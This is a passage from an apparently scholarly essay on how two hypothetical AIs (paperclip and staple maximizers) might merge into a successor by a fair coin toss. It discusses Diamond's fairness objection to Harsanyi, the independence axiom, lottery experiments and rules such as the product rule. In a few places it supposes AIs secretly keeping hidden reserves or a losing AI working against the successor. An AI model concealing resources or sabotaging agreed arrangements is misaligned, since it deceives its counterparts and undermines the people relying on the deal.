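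The successor has to receive everything, and hidden reserves are the obvious way to cheat. If B secretly keeps 5 units and loses the toss, the war model above still gives it a 0.03 chance of winning a war. If B wins the toss, it loses nothing by having kept the reserve. So hiding something is worthwhile for B unless A is likely to find it. The original AIs should also shut down after the toss, because a losing AI that keeps running could work against the successor. Forethought points out that escrow, where a third party holds assets until a deal is complete, cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. A party that expects a large income after the toss can promise to hand it over, but if it loses, it has the same reason to break that promise as B had to keep its 50 units.

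Handing over everything also leaves both parties worse off if the successor is faulty. Suppose that with probability s the successor is faulty and serves neither of them. Each party then expects 0.5 × (1 − s), which is better than the 0.3 it expects from war as long as s is below 0.4. When war is this destructive, the parties can therefore accept considerable doubt about the successor. If war carried only a 0.1 risk of ruin, each would expect 0.45 from fighting and would accept at most a 0.1 chance of a faulty successor.

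### Many small tosses

The parties can also keep their resources and toss repeatedly for small amounts, so that a loser never gains much by refusing to hand them over. Forethought suggests something similar for rival powers, which would grow in step with each other and retaliate against small violations. For this to work, each side must be able to observe the other's resources, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about future cooperation.

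Suppose A and B have linear utilities and keep their 50 units each. Each also earns 1 new unit a day, and the 2 new units are worth 2.2 if one party uses them together. Every day they toss for the pair. Each expects 1.1 from the toss, a gain of 0.1 over using its own unit. A party that has just lost can save 1 unit by refusing to pay, but this ends the arrangement. If the arrangement would otherwise continue from each day to the next with probability p, the future tosses are worth

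0.1 × p / (1 − p)

This is at least 1 when p is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Below that, the loser keeps its unit. A fixed end date would also break the arrangement, because the loser of the final toss would have no future gains to protect and would keep its unit. Both parties can foresee this, so the loser of the previous toss would keep its unit too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier toss.

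Small tosses put much less at risk than one large toss. The loser of a single toss for everything must give up 50 units and gets nothing in return, so its patience doesn't matter. The loser of a small toss must give up 1 unit and still has 50 in reserve, which also protects it if the winner breaks the agreement.

Small tosses are no use to Dai's AIs, though, because of their 60% thresholds. They need a single toss for everything, and they have to hand over their resources before either knows the result.

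## Judging the merger by Diamond's demand for a fair chance

Even when a merger goes as planned, with a fair coin and a loser that has handed over its resources, a judge can ask whether the toss made it better than giving everything to one party outright. Someone who ranks options by Harsanyi's equal-weight sum of utilities has to say no. Diamond thought this answer was wrong, and blamed the use of the independence axiom in decisions made for more than one person.

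### One good and two people

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, commented on Harsanyi's paper of 1955. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, restate his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A, or it can toss a fair coin and give the good to the winner. If having the good is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, the sums are

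- good to A: 1 + 0 = 1
- fair toss: 0.5 × (1 + 0) + 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 1

Diamond held that the toss is strictly better because it gives B a "fair shake". The argument for calling the two options equal is that exactly one person gets the good either way.

Many people share Diamond's reaction. A doctor with one kidney and two patients in equal need would probably want to draw lots. So would a mother with one treat and two children, in a well-known example by the economist Mark Machina. Epstein and Segal quote Judge Baldwin, who tried a seaman named Holmes after a shipwreck in 1841. Holmes had helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and Baldwin said the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, because a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality and oppression. Only the first of these reasons is Diamond's. An expected utility maximizer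 can accept the second, since it may expect a crew to choose badly without a lottery.

### Where the example breaks independence

Diamond's judgment conflicts with independence whatever rule the judge uses to add up utilities.

1. A and B have equal claims, so the judge is indifferent between "A gets the good" and "B gets the good".
2. Independence lets us mix both options with the same third option, at the same odds, without changing how the judge ranks them. Take "A gets the good" as the third option and 50% as the odds.
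3. Mixing "A gets the good" with itself changes nothing, so A still gets the good for certain.
4. Mixing "B gets the good" with "A gets the good" produces the fair toss.
5. The judge must therefore be indifferent between giving A the good and tossing for it.

Someone who agrees with Diamond has to reject independence or dispute how these steps describe the options. Rejecting the first step would mean claiming that one citizen deserves the good more than the other, and nothing in the example supports that.

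### When A would gain slightly more

A defender of the sum could try to accept the tie. If both options score 1, tossing the coin doesn't lower the score, so the judge may as well do it.

This fails as soon as the benefits differ. Suppose the good is worth 1.01 to A and still 1 to B. Giving it to A scores 1.01 and the toss scores 0.5 × 1.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.005, so a judge who follows the sum must give the good to A and leave B with no chance. Few people who wanted a toss in the first case would drop it for a gain of 0.005.

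Independence gives the same result. The judge now strictly prefers "A gets the good" to "B gets the good", and mixing both with "A gets the good" must preserve that preference. The judge must therefore prefer giving A the good for certain to tossing a coin for it, so the axiom does not merely leave ties open for fairness to break.

If the good is worth k to A and 1 to B, tossing a coin lowers the expected total benefit by (k − 1)/2 compared with giving the good to A. At k = 2 the loss is half of what B could gain, and many people would give the good to A. Diamond's example doesn't show at what value of k between 1.01 and 2 the toss stops being justified.

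Another reason to ignore a difference of 1% in a merger is that either party could produce one by exaggerating. A judge who tosses the coin anyway loses at most 0.005 in expectation and removes the incentive to exaggerate.

### Harsanyi's defence and Sen's answer

In his 1975 reply, Harsanyi took Diamond and the economist Amartya Sen to be claiming that independence may bind a person's own choices but not choices made for society. He argued that people who act for others should meet a higher standard of rationality than they need in their private affairs, so an axiom that binds individuals should bind governments all the more. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called the axioms of expected utility theory absolutely inescapable for policy decisions. The case for an AI built to act for many people usually starts from a similar premise, that the AI should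 satisfy these axioms. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* justifies this premise by saying that the axioms are widely agreed to be necessary for any rational agent.

Sen (1977), in *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions*, answered that one can accept a duty to be more rational on others' behalf and still deny that rationality requires independence. This seems right, because Harsanyi's argument shows that decision-makers should meet the correct standard, but the dispute is over what that standard is.

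In the kettle example, the guest can ignore the possibility of a broken kettle when she chooses between tea and coffee, because she cares only about her drink, and what she would have had in that case doesn't change it. But if the judge in Diamond's example thinks B's chance matters, he can't ignore what would have happened on tails when the coin lands heads and A wins, because that determines whether B had a chance.

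Harsanyi also advised people who found the sum too harsh to keep the rationality axioms and give up his premise that social welfare depends only on individual utilities. He added that they would then often be putting equality ahead of people's welfare. His advice does not help with Diamond's example, because the five steps never use that premise. Disliking unequal results doesn't help either, because A winning and B winning are equally unequal.

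John Rawls's maximin principle, which ranks societies by how their worst-off member fares, likewise favours the toss only if we apply it to people's chances, because in the final results the loser has 0 either way. According to Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Sen's main objection to Harsanyi's framework was apparently that it excludes this principle.

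### Whether nature has already tossed

In another reply, Harsanyi granted for the sake of argument that lotteries can make things fairer. Accidents of birth and personal history already distribute talents, health and luck at random, and he asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" run by nature. He imagined a government that could use genetic engineering to reassign everyone's genes at random, which nobody thinks would be fairer than leaving people's genes alone.

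Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but deny that this counts against Diamond. They hold that a draw by nature is as good as an artificial one, so once nature has given everyone a chance, a second draw adds nothing. They also use the example against judges who follow the sum, drawing on a point Sen had made. Such a judge is indifferent between reshuffling everyone's genes and leaving them alone, which is stranger than anything Diamond's supporters have to accept. If transplants were free and safe, the same judge would also be indifferent between leaving a person with a failed organ as they are and forcing a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with them.

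In a harder case, one of two people who differ only in eye colour must go to war, and the government always drafts the green-eyed one. Before birth, each had the same chance of green eyes, so one could call this rule a lottery. Epstein and Segal answer that if society had really adopted such a rule and stood by it, it would no longer be indifferent about whom to draft. If it is indifferent, it should draw lots. They admit that their theory doesn't determine whether society is indifferent.

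That gap matters when the parties to a merger are unequal. Sometimes nature's draw is clearly fair. If A and B each think paperclips and staples are equally likely to turn out easier to make, a successor that pursues the easier project gives both a real chance, and a coin flip would make it no fairer. Now suppose A is stronger because its makers happened to start a year earlier. The case for treating this head start as a fair draw that B has already lost, leaving B no claim to equal odds now, is much weaker than the case for treating uncertainty about costs as one. A and B were never in a position from which either could have been the early one, and neither agreed to let the date decide.

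### Writing the procedure into the outcome

Others, of whom the philosopher John Broome is the best known, accept both independence and Diamond's preference for the toss, and argue that the example misdescribes the outcomes. If it matters how B came to lose, then "B loses after a fair toss" and "B loses without having had a chance" are different outcomes, just as earning money differs from stealing it. The second step of the argument then no longer produces the toss, because the toss leads to the first kind of outcome and the mixture contains the second.

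With this change, a sum of utilities can favour the toss. Suppose losing without a chance lowers B's utility by an extra 0.1. Giving the good to A now scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the toss still scores 1. If A's benefit is 1.01, the scores are 0.91 and 1.005. The toss remains better until A's benefit reaches 1.2, when both options score 1.1. So once someone has put a number on the unfairness, we can also use the redescription to answer the question that Diamond's example left open.

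Critics object that no choice would then violate independence, because anyone accused of violating it could claim that the outcomes differed in some way that mattered to them. One can answer this by allowing a new description only when the difference gives a good reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Having had a fair chance is plausibly such a difference, while having won on a Tuesday is not. But then whether Diamond's preference violates independence depends on whether fairness is a good reason for it, so Harsanyi's defenders can keep the axiom but cannot use it to argue against the toss.

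If every outcome includes a record of the chances that led to it, a technical problem also arises. An expected utility maximizer must be able to rank every mixture of outcomes, including one in which B is certain to lose "after a fair toss". That option is impossible, because B has no fair chance if it is certain to lose. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem constructs whatever lotteries it needs, but many of them are impossible under this description of outcomes, so the proof no longer works as written.

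The reply has a more basic problem for A and B, because the extra penalty of 0.1 applies to a person who minds unfair treatment. B wants only staples, so losing by coin flip and losing by decree are both worth 0 to it. The designers could still make the successor count unfairness as a loss, but they would be adding a value that neither A nor B holds. By the converse of Harsanyi's theorem, the successor would then sometimes act against the preferences of both.

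### How little fairness it takes

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that even a milder concern for fairness than Diamond's is incompatible with independence. They consider someone choosing between pairs of payments, each made up of "money for me" and "money for you", and they allow only one kind of lottery, a fair coin toss between two such pairs.

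Suppose I like (8 for me, 5 for you) at least as much as (7, 7). Now suppose we flip a coin. On heads, I get 1,000 and you get nothing. On tails, we get either (8, 5) or (7, 7), and I must choose which in advance. If I now choose (7, 7) because you do so badly on heads, I violate independence, since mixing both pairs with the same third option changed my preference. Fudenberg and Levine call this "fairness for you". Their condition requires only that a person reason this way for some set of payments. They prove that nobody can satisfy both this condition and independence.

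Their second theorem covers the reverse case, fairness for me. Here I would refuse to enrich myself at your expense if that were the only outcome, but would accept it as one side of a coin flip whose other side treated me badly enough. This also contradicts independence. Each proof takes only a line or two, because the fairness conditions directly describe cases in which the axiom fails. The results show how little a person has to care about chances before expected utility theory no longer describes their preferences.

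The third theorem concerns ex post fairness, which here means preferring a coin flip where we both win a prize or both lose to one where exactly one of us wins. Suppose I have this preference and you win on tails. Then I would rather win on tails too. If my attitude to my own gambles doesn't depend on what you get, I must still want to win on tails when you win on heads. But then I prefer the flip where exactly one of us wins. If it makes no difference which side of the coin we call heads, this contradicts the preference I started with.

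Fudenberg and Levine apply these results to five standard economic models of people who care about fairness. All five score payments that are certain, and there are two obvious ways to extend them to lotteries. One can average the scores of the possible results, as expected utility theory does, or work out each person's average payment and score those averages. The table shows both for a rule proposed by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Under this rule, my score is my own money, minus an amount for every unit by which you are ahead of me (here 0.8) and a smaller amount for every unit by which I am ahead of you (here 0.6). Each prize is worth 1.

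| Option | Averaging the scores | Scoring the average payments |
|---|---|---|
| I keep the only prize | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| We toss a fair coin for it | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| A coin gives both of us a prize or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first method, I rate the last coin above the toss, so I care about equal results, but I can't rate the toss above both keeping the prize and giving it away, whatever the numbers are. With the second method, I prefer the toss to keeping the prize, but I am indifferent between the two coins. A blend of the two methods has both kinds of fairness, but it violates independence, and my attitude to my own gambles no longer ignores yours.

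The same limit applies to successors, because Harsanyi's Pareto condition depends only on each party's separate expectations. If a designer keeps that condition and drops independence, the successor can value fair chances but not equal results. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs lose little by this, because no outcome lets both of them succeed. Parties who could succeed or fail together might lose more, because equal results might matter to them.

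### What follows if Diamond is right

Accepting Diamond's judgment rules out more than Harsanyi's sum. It rules out any method that scores each final result without regard to the chances that led to it and then combines the scores, even if the method penalizes inequality or avoids risk. Such a method gives "A gets the good" and "B gets the good" the same score, so it must give every lottery between them that score too, and a coin flip can't score better than giving the good to A outright. A method that counts fair chances has to consider how good each person's prospects are before the result is known.

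Suppose a judge looks at people's prospects and agrees with them whenever they all prefer one option. Ann and Bob could toss a coin for $100, or the judge could give it to Ann. Which is better depends on two amounts. The first is the sure amount that Ann and Bob would each find as good as a half chance of $100. The second is the amount that, given to each of them, the judge would find as good as $100 for Ann and nothing for Bob. If Ann and Bob don't mind risk, the first is $50. If the judge dislikes inequality, the second might be $40. The toss is then better, because it is as good as $50 each and the gift is only as good as $40 each. But if Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that the half chance is worth only $35 to them, the judge should give Ann the money.

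When people share the same attitude to risk, the toss is better exactly when the judge is more averse to inequality than they are to risk. Diamond's example makes the toss look better whenever people share an attitude to risk, but there is no obvious reason why the judge must always be more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

The difficulty is worse under theories that treat people as more cautious than expected utility theory does. In one family of these theories, a cautious person treats a probability of 0.5 as if it were 0.25. If a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a kidney, the chance is then worth a quarter of a kidney to each of them. The toss is worth 0.5 in total, while giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 1. A judge would need a strong dislike of inequality to prefer the toss despite this difference.

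The opposite assumption works better. Suppose a chance is a good in itself, and the first part of a chance is worth more than the last, as with food or money. If a half chance is worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss is worth 1.2 in total, so even a judge who only adds up what is good for people will prefer it. The assumption has some independent support because it also explains why people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown ones. An awkward consequence is that someone who enjoys taking chances might be entitled to a larger or smaller share of them than someone who doesn't.

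None of this carries over easily to A and B. They are expected utility maximizers, so a half chance is worth exactly 0.5 to each of them and the two chances always add up to 1. A chance may plausibly be good for a patient waiting for a kidney whether or not the patient values it, but it is hard to see what good a chance could do an agent that wants only paperclips, apart from the paperclips it may bring. If the toss is the better choice with parties like these, the reason has to be the judge's own concern for equality between them.

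### Who prefers the coin in a merger

The next table shows how everyone involved in a merger rates the three options for an indivisible prize.

| Who is rating | All paperclips | Fair toss | All staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Successor that received A's goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nobody in the table rates the toss above both prizes. A would rather have paperclips for certain and accepts the toss only because it can't get that. B accepts it for the same reason. Neither cares whether the other has a chance. The successor that received A's goal would have been content with no toss, and the judge doesn't mind either way.

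The Pareto condition does not favour the toss either. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish an ex ante version of the condition from an ex post one, and neither version ranks the toss against paperclips. Before the toss, B prefers it and A prefers paperclips outright. Afterwards, one party has won and the other has lost, as would have happened without a toss.

This clarifies Dai's remark that the two AIs jointly prefer a toss to either prize. Both prefer the toss to war and know that neither will agree to the other's prize, but they don't both prefer the toss to paperclips. Independence fails only if we treat the pair as a single agent.

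A contract between the two can therefore give B a fair chance even though no expected utility maximizer in the story values fair chances. A chance conceded out of self-interest can still be fair, just as two selfish children treat each other fairly when they toss a coin for the last slice. Diamond's example doesn't support the objection that such a chance is unfair, because it concerns what the procedure gives B, not why the government chose it.

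Diamond's objection does apply when someone who follows a fixed weighted sum can decide without the parties' agreement, because that person has no reason to hold the toss. If the parties want fair chances, they should write the toss into the contract before they give anyone the authority to skip it.

### A lottery for consent and a lottery for fairness

A merger may include a lottery because one party would refuse to join without it, or because the parties have equal claims and owe each other an equal chance. Both reasons can support the same coin flip, but they support different odds when one party is stronger. The table uses the bargaining formula for the odds and assumes that A and B have equally good claims to the prize.

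| A's chance in a war | B's chance in a war | A's odds that both accept | A's odds under Nash bargaining | A's odds if claims are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 only | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, a fair coin satisfies both reasons. In the last row, A can take the prize without B's consent, so A has no need to offer a lottery. Diamond's argument applies equally to both rows, because B's claim to a fair chance doesn't depend on its ability to fight. B needs the argument most in the last row, where A has no selfish reason to give B a chance.

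The second row is the case a designer is likely to meet. Both parties accept odds of 0.6 to 0.4, but Diamond's argument doesn't justify these odds. If the judge is indifferent about who gets the prize, then by Epstein and Segal's reasoning, preferring a 60-40 lottery to its reverse would contradict that indifference by showing a bias towards A. A judge who wants fair chances would choose 50-50. That is at the edge of the range both accept, because it leaves A with exactly what it expected from war and gives B the whole gain from peace.

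Unequal odds can be better than no lottery. A judge who thinks a fair toss is best should also think a 60-40 lottery is closer to it than giving A the outcome outright. In the third row, A would refuse a fair coin, and a judge who insisted on one might cause a war in which B's chance was only 0.02. Odds of 0.94 to 0.06 are far from fair, but they triple B's chance.

To defend 0.6 to 0.4 as fair, one has to argue that A has the better claim. For example, A might have contributed 60 of the 100 units in the merger, and an undisputed contribution is a respectable reason for a larger chance. This argument differs from the one about war, even if both produce the same odds. A judge can tell them apart by asking whether the odds would change if the parties' weapons changed but their contributions did not. A's odds rose, for instance, when it adopted a more destructive fallback, although it had done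 nothing to deserve the prize more. Odds that change in this way reflect what B had to concede to avoid a war, and B's agreeing to them doesn't make them fair.

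## What people choose when they can toss a coin between others

Diamond expected his readers to share his preference for the toss. Economists have since offered people similar tosses, some with real money at stake. A subject who chooses the coin may not agree with Diamond, because people who don't mind who wins may toss a coin just to settle the matter. To distinguish a preference for the toss from indifference, an experimenter has to charge for the coin or make one outcome better than the other.

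### A mother with one sweet

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, adapted Machina's example of the mother by asking 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one sweet, which she could give to either child or award by a coin toss. About 95% chose the toss. A mother who follows Harsanyi's equal-weight sum might also choose the toss, because she finds all three options equally good.

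Another 101 people answered a version in which the sweet is green. The first child likes green sweets best and the second likes red ones. Now 67% chose the toss, and the rest gave the sweet to the first child. A toss no longer maximizes the equal-weight sum, so this suggests that many people would give up some total enjoyment to let both children have a chance. But the question was hypothetical, and some of the 67% may have been indifferent about who got the sweet because they thought a child's taste in sweets gives it no better claim.

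In an experiment by Karni, Salmon and Sopher (2008), as Sandroni and colleagues describe it, one subject in a group of three could give up some of their own chance of a prize to make the procedure fairer between the other two. A substantial fraction did, and indifference can't explain why they would reduce their own chance of winning. However, none of the options gave a certain outcome, so the experiment could not test whether anyone prefers a lottery to both of its prizes, which an expected utility maximizer never does.

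### A coin that costs ten cents

The main experiments by Sandroni and colleagues, run in Munich in 2008, do offer certain outcomes. They paired each decider with a recipient who had no say. The decider could

- take €7.50 and leave the recipient nothing;
- take €5 and give the recipient €5;
- have a computer pick one of these two options at even odds.

In a second version, choosing the computer's draw cost the decider and the recipient €0.10 each. (The recipient's payment in the selfish option rose from nothing to €0.50 so that the fee could be deducted.) The draw then gave either €7.40 to the decider and €0.40 to the recipient, or €4.90 to each. Both people were worse off under either result than if the decider had chosen the same option directly, so even a decider who was indifferent between the two options should have avoided the draw.

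A third version replaced the recipient with a charity, and three more replaced the gift with a coffee mug for the decider.

| Choice | Deciders | Kept the money | Gave it up | Took the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €7.50 for oneself or €5 each | 46 | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Almost the same, with a fee for the draw | 48 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| €1 for oneself or for the Red Cross | 60 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
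| €2.50 or a mug with tea | 48 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| €2.50 or a mug without tea | 48 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| €1.50 or a mug without tea | 44 | 55% | 34% | 11% |

The 21% who paid for the draw are the best evidence here that some people strictly prefer it. The fee was only 1.6% of the €6.25 that a decider could expect from a free draw, so the result doesn't show how much they would have paid. It also doesn't show how strongly a fee discourages people, because the fall from 28% to 21% is not statistically significant, and a test with fewer than 50 people per group could easily miss a real effect of that size.

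The mug versions test whether people simply like leaving decisions to chance. In the first, 6% of people took a free draw over a mug, and in another 11% did, compared with 21% who paid for a draw that affected someone else. The difference between 21% and 6% is unlikely to be an accident, but the difference between 21% and 11% could well be.

### Other reasons for taking the draw

These deciders could have chosen €5 each for certain. Those who took the draw instead chose a gamble that left the recipient with little or nothing half the time. In the free version, the draw gave the decider €6.25 and the recipient €2.50 on average, halfway between the two direct options. It may therefore have appealed to people who wanted to give something, but less than the full amount. Sandroni and colleagues accept this as a possible motive, and they don't claim that people would still gamble if they could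 divide the money in any proportion.

Alice and Bob used a lottery over their cake for the same reason. A single decider who prefers such a compromise still violates independence, but this preference is different from Diamond's preference for giving equal chances to people with equal claims.

Indecision is another possible motive for tossing a coin. Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, studied this motive in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They let the second player accept with a chosen probability and measured how much players would pay for this option. They link the wish to randomize to a conflict between wanting the money and wanting an equal division. Someone with this conflict may want a coin toss to settle it, whether or not the toss is fair to anyone.

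Some people also mix their choices out of habit. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked subjects the same question twenty times at once, so they could randomize by varying their answers. A sizable fraction did so in every kind of task, even when one answer was better than the other whatever happened. Sandroni and colleagues had different people make the mug choices and the gift choices, so they couldn't tell which of their deciders had this habit. The mug results suggest that it accounts for part of the 28%, but probably not most of it.

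A wish to look good to the recipient is a less likely explanation, because a quarter of the deciders in the Red Cross version took the draw even though the Red Cross knew nothing about the experiment. These deciders may still have wanted to look good to the experimenters or to themselves.

### Sharing money or sharing chances

In a different kind of experiment, the decider sets the odds. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’*, had 128 subjects in Amsterdam act as deciders or passive recipients. Each decider divided ten tokens between the two of them, with a prize of €20 for each person in the basic case. The tokens had three different meanings:

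- money, with each token worth a tenth of the holder's prize;
- shares in a single draw, with each token adding 10 percentage points to the holder's chance, so that exactly one person won;
- shares in separate draws, with the same chances, so that both people, one or neither could win.

For an expected utility maximizer, the value of the single draw changes linearly with the odds, so a maximizer who would rather win than lose should keep all ten tokens, however much they dislike inequality. Giving away some but not all of the tokens therefore shows a concern for the recipient's chance, unless the decider is exactly indifferent about who wins.

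The separate draws test whether people care about final payments. Giving each person five tokens gives both a 50% chance in either kind of draw, but both can win only in separate draws. Someone who looks only at each person's chances should therefore divide the tokens the same way in both kinds, while someone who also cares about final payments may not.

About half the deciders kept everything throughout. Another 35 gave away at least one token when the tokens were money. The table shows the average share of tokens these 35 gave away in the basic case, next to results from a similar experiment at the University of Maryland, reported in *Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2012). The 76 Maryland deciders divided 100 tokens for prizes of $10, and their figures include those who gave nothing.

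| Meaning of the tokens | Krawczyk and Le Lec, 35 generous deciders | Brock and colleagues, all 76 deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 24% | 21% |
| Single draw, one winner | 13% | 18% |
| Separate draws | 20% | 16% |

In both experiments, people gave away chances in the single draw. In Maryland, 33 of the 76 deciders (43%) did so. Only 12 of them offered exactly even odds, while 15 gave the recipient a smaller chance than their own and 6 gave a larger one.

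Fewer deciders shared when sharing cost them more than it gave the recipient. In Amsterdam, some rounds had a prize of €30 for the decider and €10 for the recipient, so giving away a token in either kind of draw cost the decider an expected €3 and gave the recipient an expected €1. In those rounds, about three quarters of the deciders kept every token.

The evidence on final payments is mixed. The generous deciders in Amsterdam gave less in the single draw than in separate draws, which suggests that they cared whether both people could win. In Maryland the difference was in the opposite direction and not significant. Brock and colleagues still concluded from two other tasks that people care about final payments as well as chances. In those tasks the decider's own money was certain, and each token given away bought the recipient a chance of a prize. Deciders gave less than when both people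 received money for certain, although the expected amounts were the same.

In a comment published in 2016, Krawczyk and Le Lec agreed that both concerns are probably real but argued that these two tasks don't prove it. A decider who dislikes risk may think a 1% chance of $10 is worth less than 10 cents to the recipient, and so give less. Recipients in Maryland also saw only their final payment. They could usually work out the decider's choice when the tokens were money, but not when a draw decided the payment, so the draw made it easier for deciders to be selfish without being found out.

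Neither objection undermines the finding that people share chances. Risk aversion gives a decider no reason to give up part of a chance of winning. The Maryland deciders who shared their chances couldn't have been trying to impress the recipients, who never learned of it. The Amsterdam experiment is weaker on this point because recipients learned the decider's choice in the round that counted.

Of the 35 generous deciders in Amsterdam, 32% behaved as if only chances mattered and 15% as if only final payments mattered. Another 25% fitted both descriptions, usually because they gave little in either draw, and 28% fitted neither. The classification allowed differences of up to about 10%, so the true share of people who care only about chances may be lower.

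### How the people on the receiving end respond

Both parties must consent to a merger, so it also matters how people react to a draw someone else proposes. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, studied a game in which two players gain by agreeing but each prefers a different agreement. Adding an unbiased lottery to the possible proposals had much the same effect on what players accepted as adding an unbiased division. In a second game, players accepted a lopsided result more readily from an unbiased draw than from a biased one.

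Sandroni and colleagues also report from the same work that players often rejected a lopsided offer when the proposer could have made an unbiased one, but much less often when no unbiased offer was possible. Together these results suggest that a stronger party takes a risk by withholding a coin toss the other side knows was available.

Two human parties may also disagree about whether to gamble at all, with the weaker asking for a coin toss when the stronger would rather divide. In *Sharing or gambling?*, Kocher, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2013) let a decider either share a resource or use a random device that gave all of it to one of two people. Deciders in the weaker position were more willing to gamble than those in the stronger position.

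Recipients do not expect much generosity. In Maryland, 58% of them predicted they would get no chance in the single draw, and 57% of deciders gave them none.

### From human choosers to A and B

The largest difference in these results is between people who had a stake in the outcome and people who didn't. About 95% of people chose a coin toss between two imaginary children, but 43% gave a real recipient any chance of winning a prize the chooser could have kept for certain. Some of this gap may exist because the first choice was hypothetical and the second involved real money. Even so, a human judge outside a merger is likely to want a toss, while a human party that can take everything often won't offer one, which is one more reason to write the toss into the contract.

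We can infer little from the experiments about how A and B would behave. Some people pay to give a stranger a chance, but A wants only paperclips and would not give up any to give B a chance. In Kocher and colleagues' experiment, the people deciding became more or less cautious depending on who was ahead, whereas A's and B's utility functions fix their attitudes to risk. The results matter more when people decide on the merger, for example if A and B belong to two companies whose owners must approve it.

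The popularity of the coin doesn't make it rational to prefer it. Sandroni and colleagues also gave the 46 deciders in their basic version a pair of hypothetical gambles, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which many people violate independence even though nobody else is affected. About 35% violated it, more than the 28% who took the draw. Someone who thinks those violations are mistakes can say the same of taking the draw, so counting the people who make either choice won't settle whether it is rational.

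Only one person made both choices, though, while four or five would have done so if the choices were unrelated. So the people who took the draw were not just careless with probabilities, and whatever led them to take it seems to be specific to choices that affect someone else.

Harsanyi relied on the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, and these experiments don't test those. A closer test would be to explain the argument from independence to people who had paid for a coin, then let them choose again. Agranov and colleagues found that an intervention changed the behaviour of some subjects who mixed a better answer with a worse one, so part of the demand for coins might also disappear. If most people kept the coin after hearing the argument, Harsanyi's defenders could no longer dismiss their preference as a careless mistake, but they could still say it was wrong.

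## Building a successor that values fair chances

Writing a coin toss into the contract protects B only in the cases the contract covers. In other cases, as Ngo objected, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities can't respect each party's interests separately, even if a lottery chose the weights. He thought this made merging very risky for parties who can't consider every possibility in advance, which in realistic settings means everyone. Suppose a successor with a weight of 0.51 on A finds an ore deposit that nobody knew about when the parties signed. If both utilities are linear in ore, A gets all of it.

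The designers could instead build a successor that itself prefers to give both parties a chance, but they would have to give up the independence axiom. A successor that values equal results can keep the axiom, but it will sometimes overrule A and B when they agree. The rules below differ in which of these drawbacks they have. Each rule can be tested by comparing two ways to award an indivisible prize worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Giving the prize to A yields expected utilities of (1, 0) for the parties, and flipping a fair coin yields (0.5, 0.5).

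### Multiplying the expectations

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed multiplying the parties' expected utilities instead of adding them. He calls an agent that does this geometrically rational, after the geometric average. The scores are

- award to A: 1 × 0 = 0
- fair coin: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The successor has to calculate each party's expected utility first, and then multiply those utilities together. If it instead multiplied the parties' utilities in each final outcome and then averaged the products, the coin flip would also score 0, because one party always ends up with nothing.

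Under this product rule the successor wants the toss, so A and B don't have to hold it before they build the successor. The rule can also give the parties different weights, by raising A's expected utility to the power w and B's to the power 1 − w. For a single prize, the best lottery then gives A a chance of w. Moving w from 0.50 to 0.51 raises A's chance by one percentage point, whereas the same change in a weighted sum gives A the whole prize. In the ore example, A would get 51% of the ore, or a 51% chance of all of it. The baker's offer of one extra cake if Alice gets all of them also loses under the product rule, because 101 × 0 is less than 50 × 50.

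The rule depends on where each scale starts. Adding 1 to all of B's utilities makes losing worth 1 to B and winning worth 2, without changing B's preferences. If A wins with probability q, the product is now q × (2 − q), which is largest at q = 1, so A gets the prize outright. The designers therefore have to agree on a zero point for each party. If they choose the disagreement point, the rule is Nash bargaining, and B's chance again depends on how well it would do in a war. A judge who thinks the parties have equal claims would put both zeros at "no prize". The successor must also exclude options that leave a party below its zero, since two negative numbers have a positive product.

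No choice of zero point makes the Nash bargaining rule compatible with independence. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* notes that the Nash bargaining solution can't be the outcome ranked highest by any social preference that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.

### Between the sum and the product

Epstein and Segal asked what remains of Harsanyi's theorem if society prefers the coin in Diamond's example. They kept expected utility for the individuals but replaced independence for society with two weaker rules. They also required society to prefer any option that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

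- *Mixture symmetry*: if society is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between a lottery over them and the same lottery with the odds reversed.
- *Randomization preference*: if society is indifferent between two options, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, a fair toss between them is strictly better than either.

In Diamond's example, mixture symmetry makes a lottery with odds of 1/3 to 2/3 as good as one with the odds reversed. Independence would also make both lotteries as good as giving A the prize. Together the two rules make the fair toss the best lottery between two tied options on which people disagree.

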